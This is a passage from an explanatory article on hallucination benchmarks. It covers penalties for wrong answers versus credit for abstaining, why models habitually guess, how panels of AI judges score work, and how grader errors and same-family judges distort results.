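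Wang and colleagues suspect that the tendency to answer is a deep habit, since explicit penalties and instructions barely changed it. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account, because a model that has only ever gained by answering would form such a habit. But if Wang and colleagues are right, open rubrics would do little for existing models with this habit until developers trained them to follow the rubrics.

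Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use. A model that abstains correctly when told the penalty for errors may still misjudge how serious an error would be when no penalty is stated, for example when someone asks about an elevator's weight limit. They also argue that higher accuracy won't eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer.

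A direct test would have a developer choose among the same candidate models under two scoring rules over several rounds of development, then compare how often the resulting models guess. The training experiments described earlier show that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not how much a public ranking changes the rewards that developers choose.

### When the grader is in doubt

Penalties for errors and credit for abstentions deal with the agent's doubt about its answer. The grader may also doubt whether an answer is right, and benchmarks handle this differently. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three AI judges for several tests. On its legal test, a task's score is the share of judges who find that the work meets every criterion, so convincing two of the three earns 0.67, provided the work contains no serious hallucination. On its medical-records test, the majority decides,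 so convincing two judges earns full marks and convincing one earns nothing. Neither test deducts anything further for disagreement among the judges.

A grader's mistakes also matter more as the penalty for errors rises. Suppose a model answers every question correctly and the grader wrongly rejects one answer in ten. With no penalty, the model scores 0.9. With a penalty of 9, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as a model that abstains on every question. A benchmark that sets a 90% confidence threshold therefore needs a grader that is wrong much less than 10% of the time.

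A judge can share errors with the model it grades, as well as with other judges. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning models, warns that agreement between a judge and a model from the same family is weak evidence that an answer is true. In one benchmark it describes, GPT-4o both writes and scores the answers.
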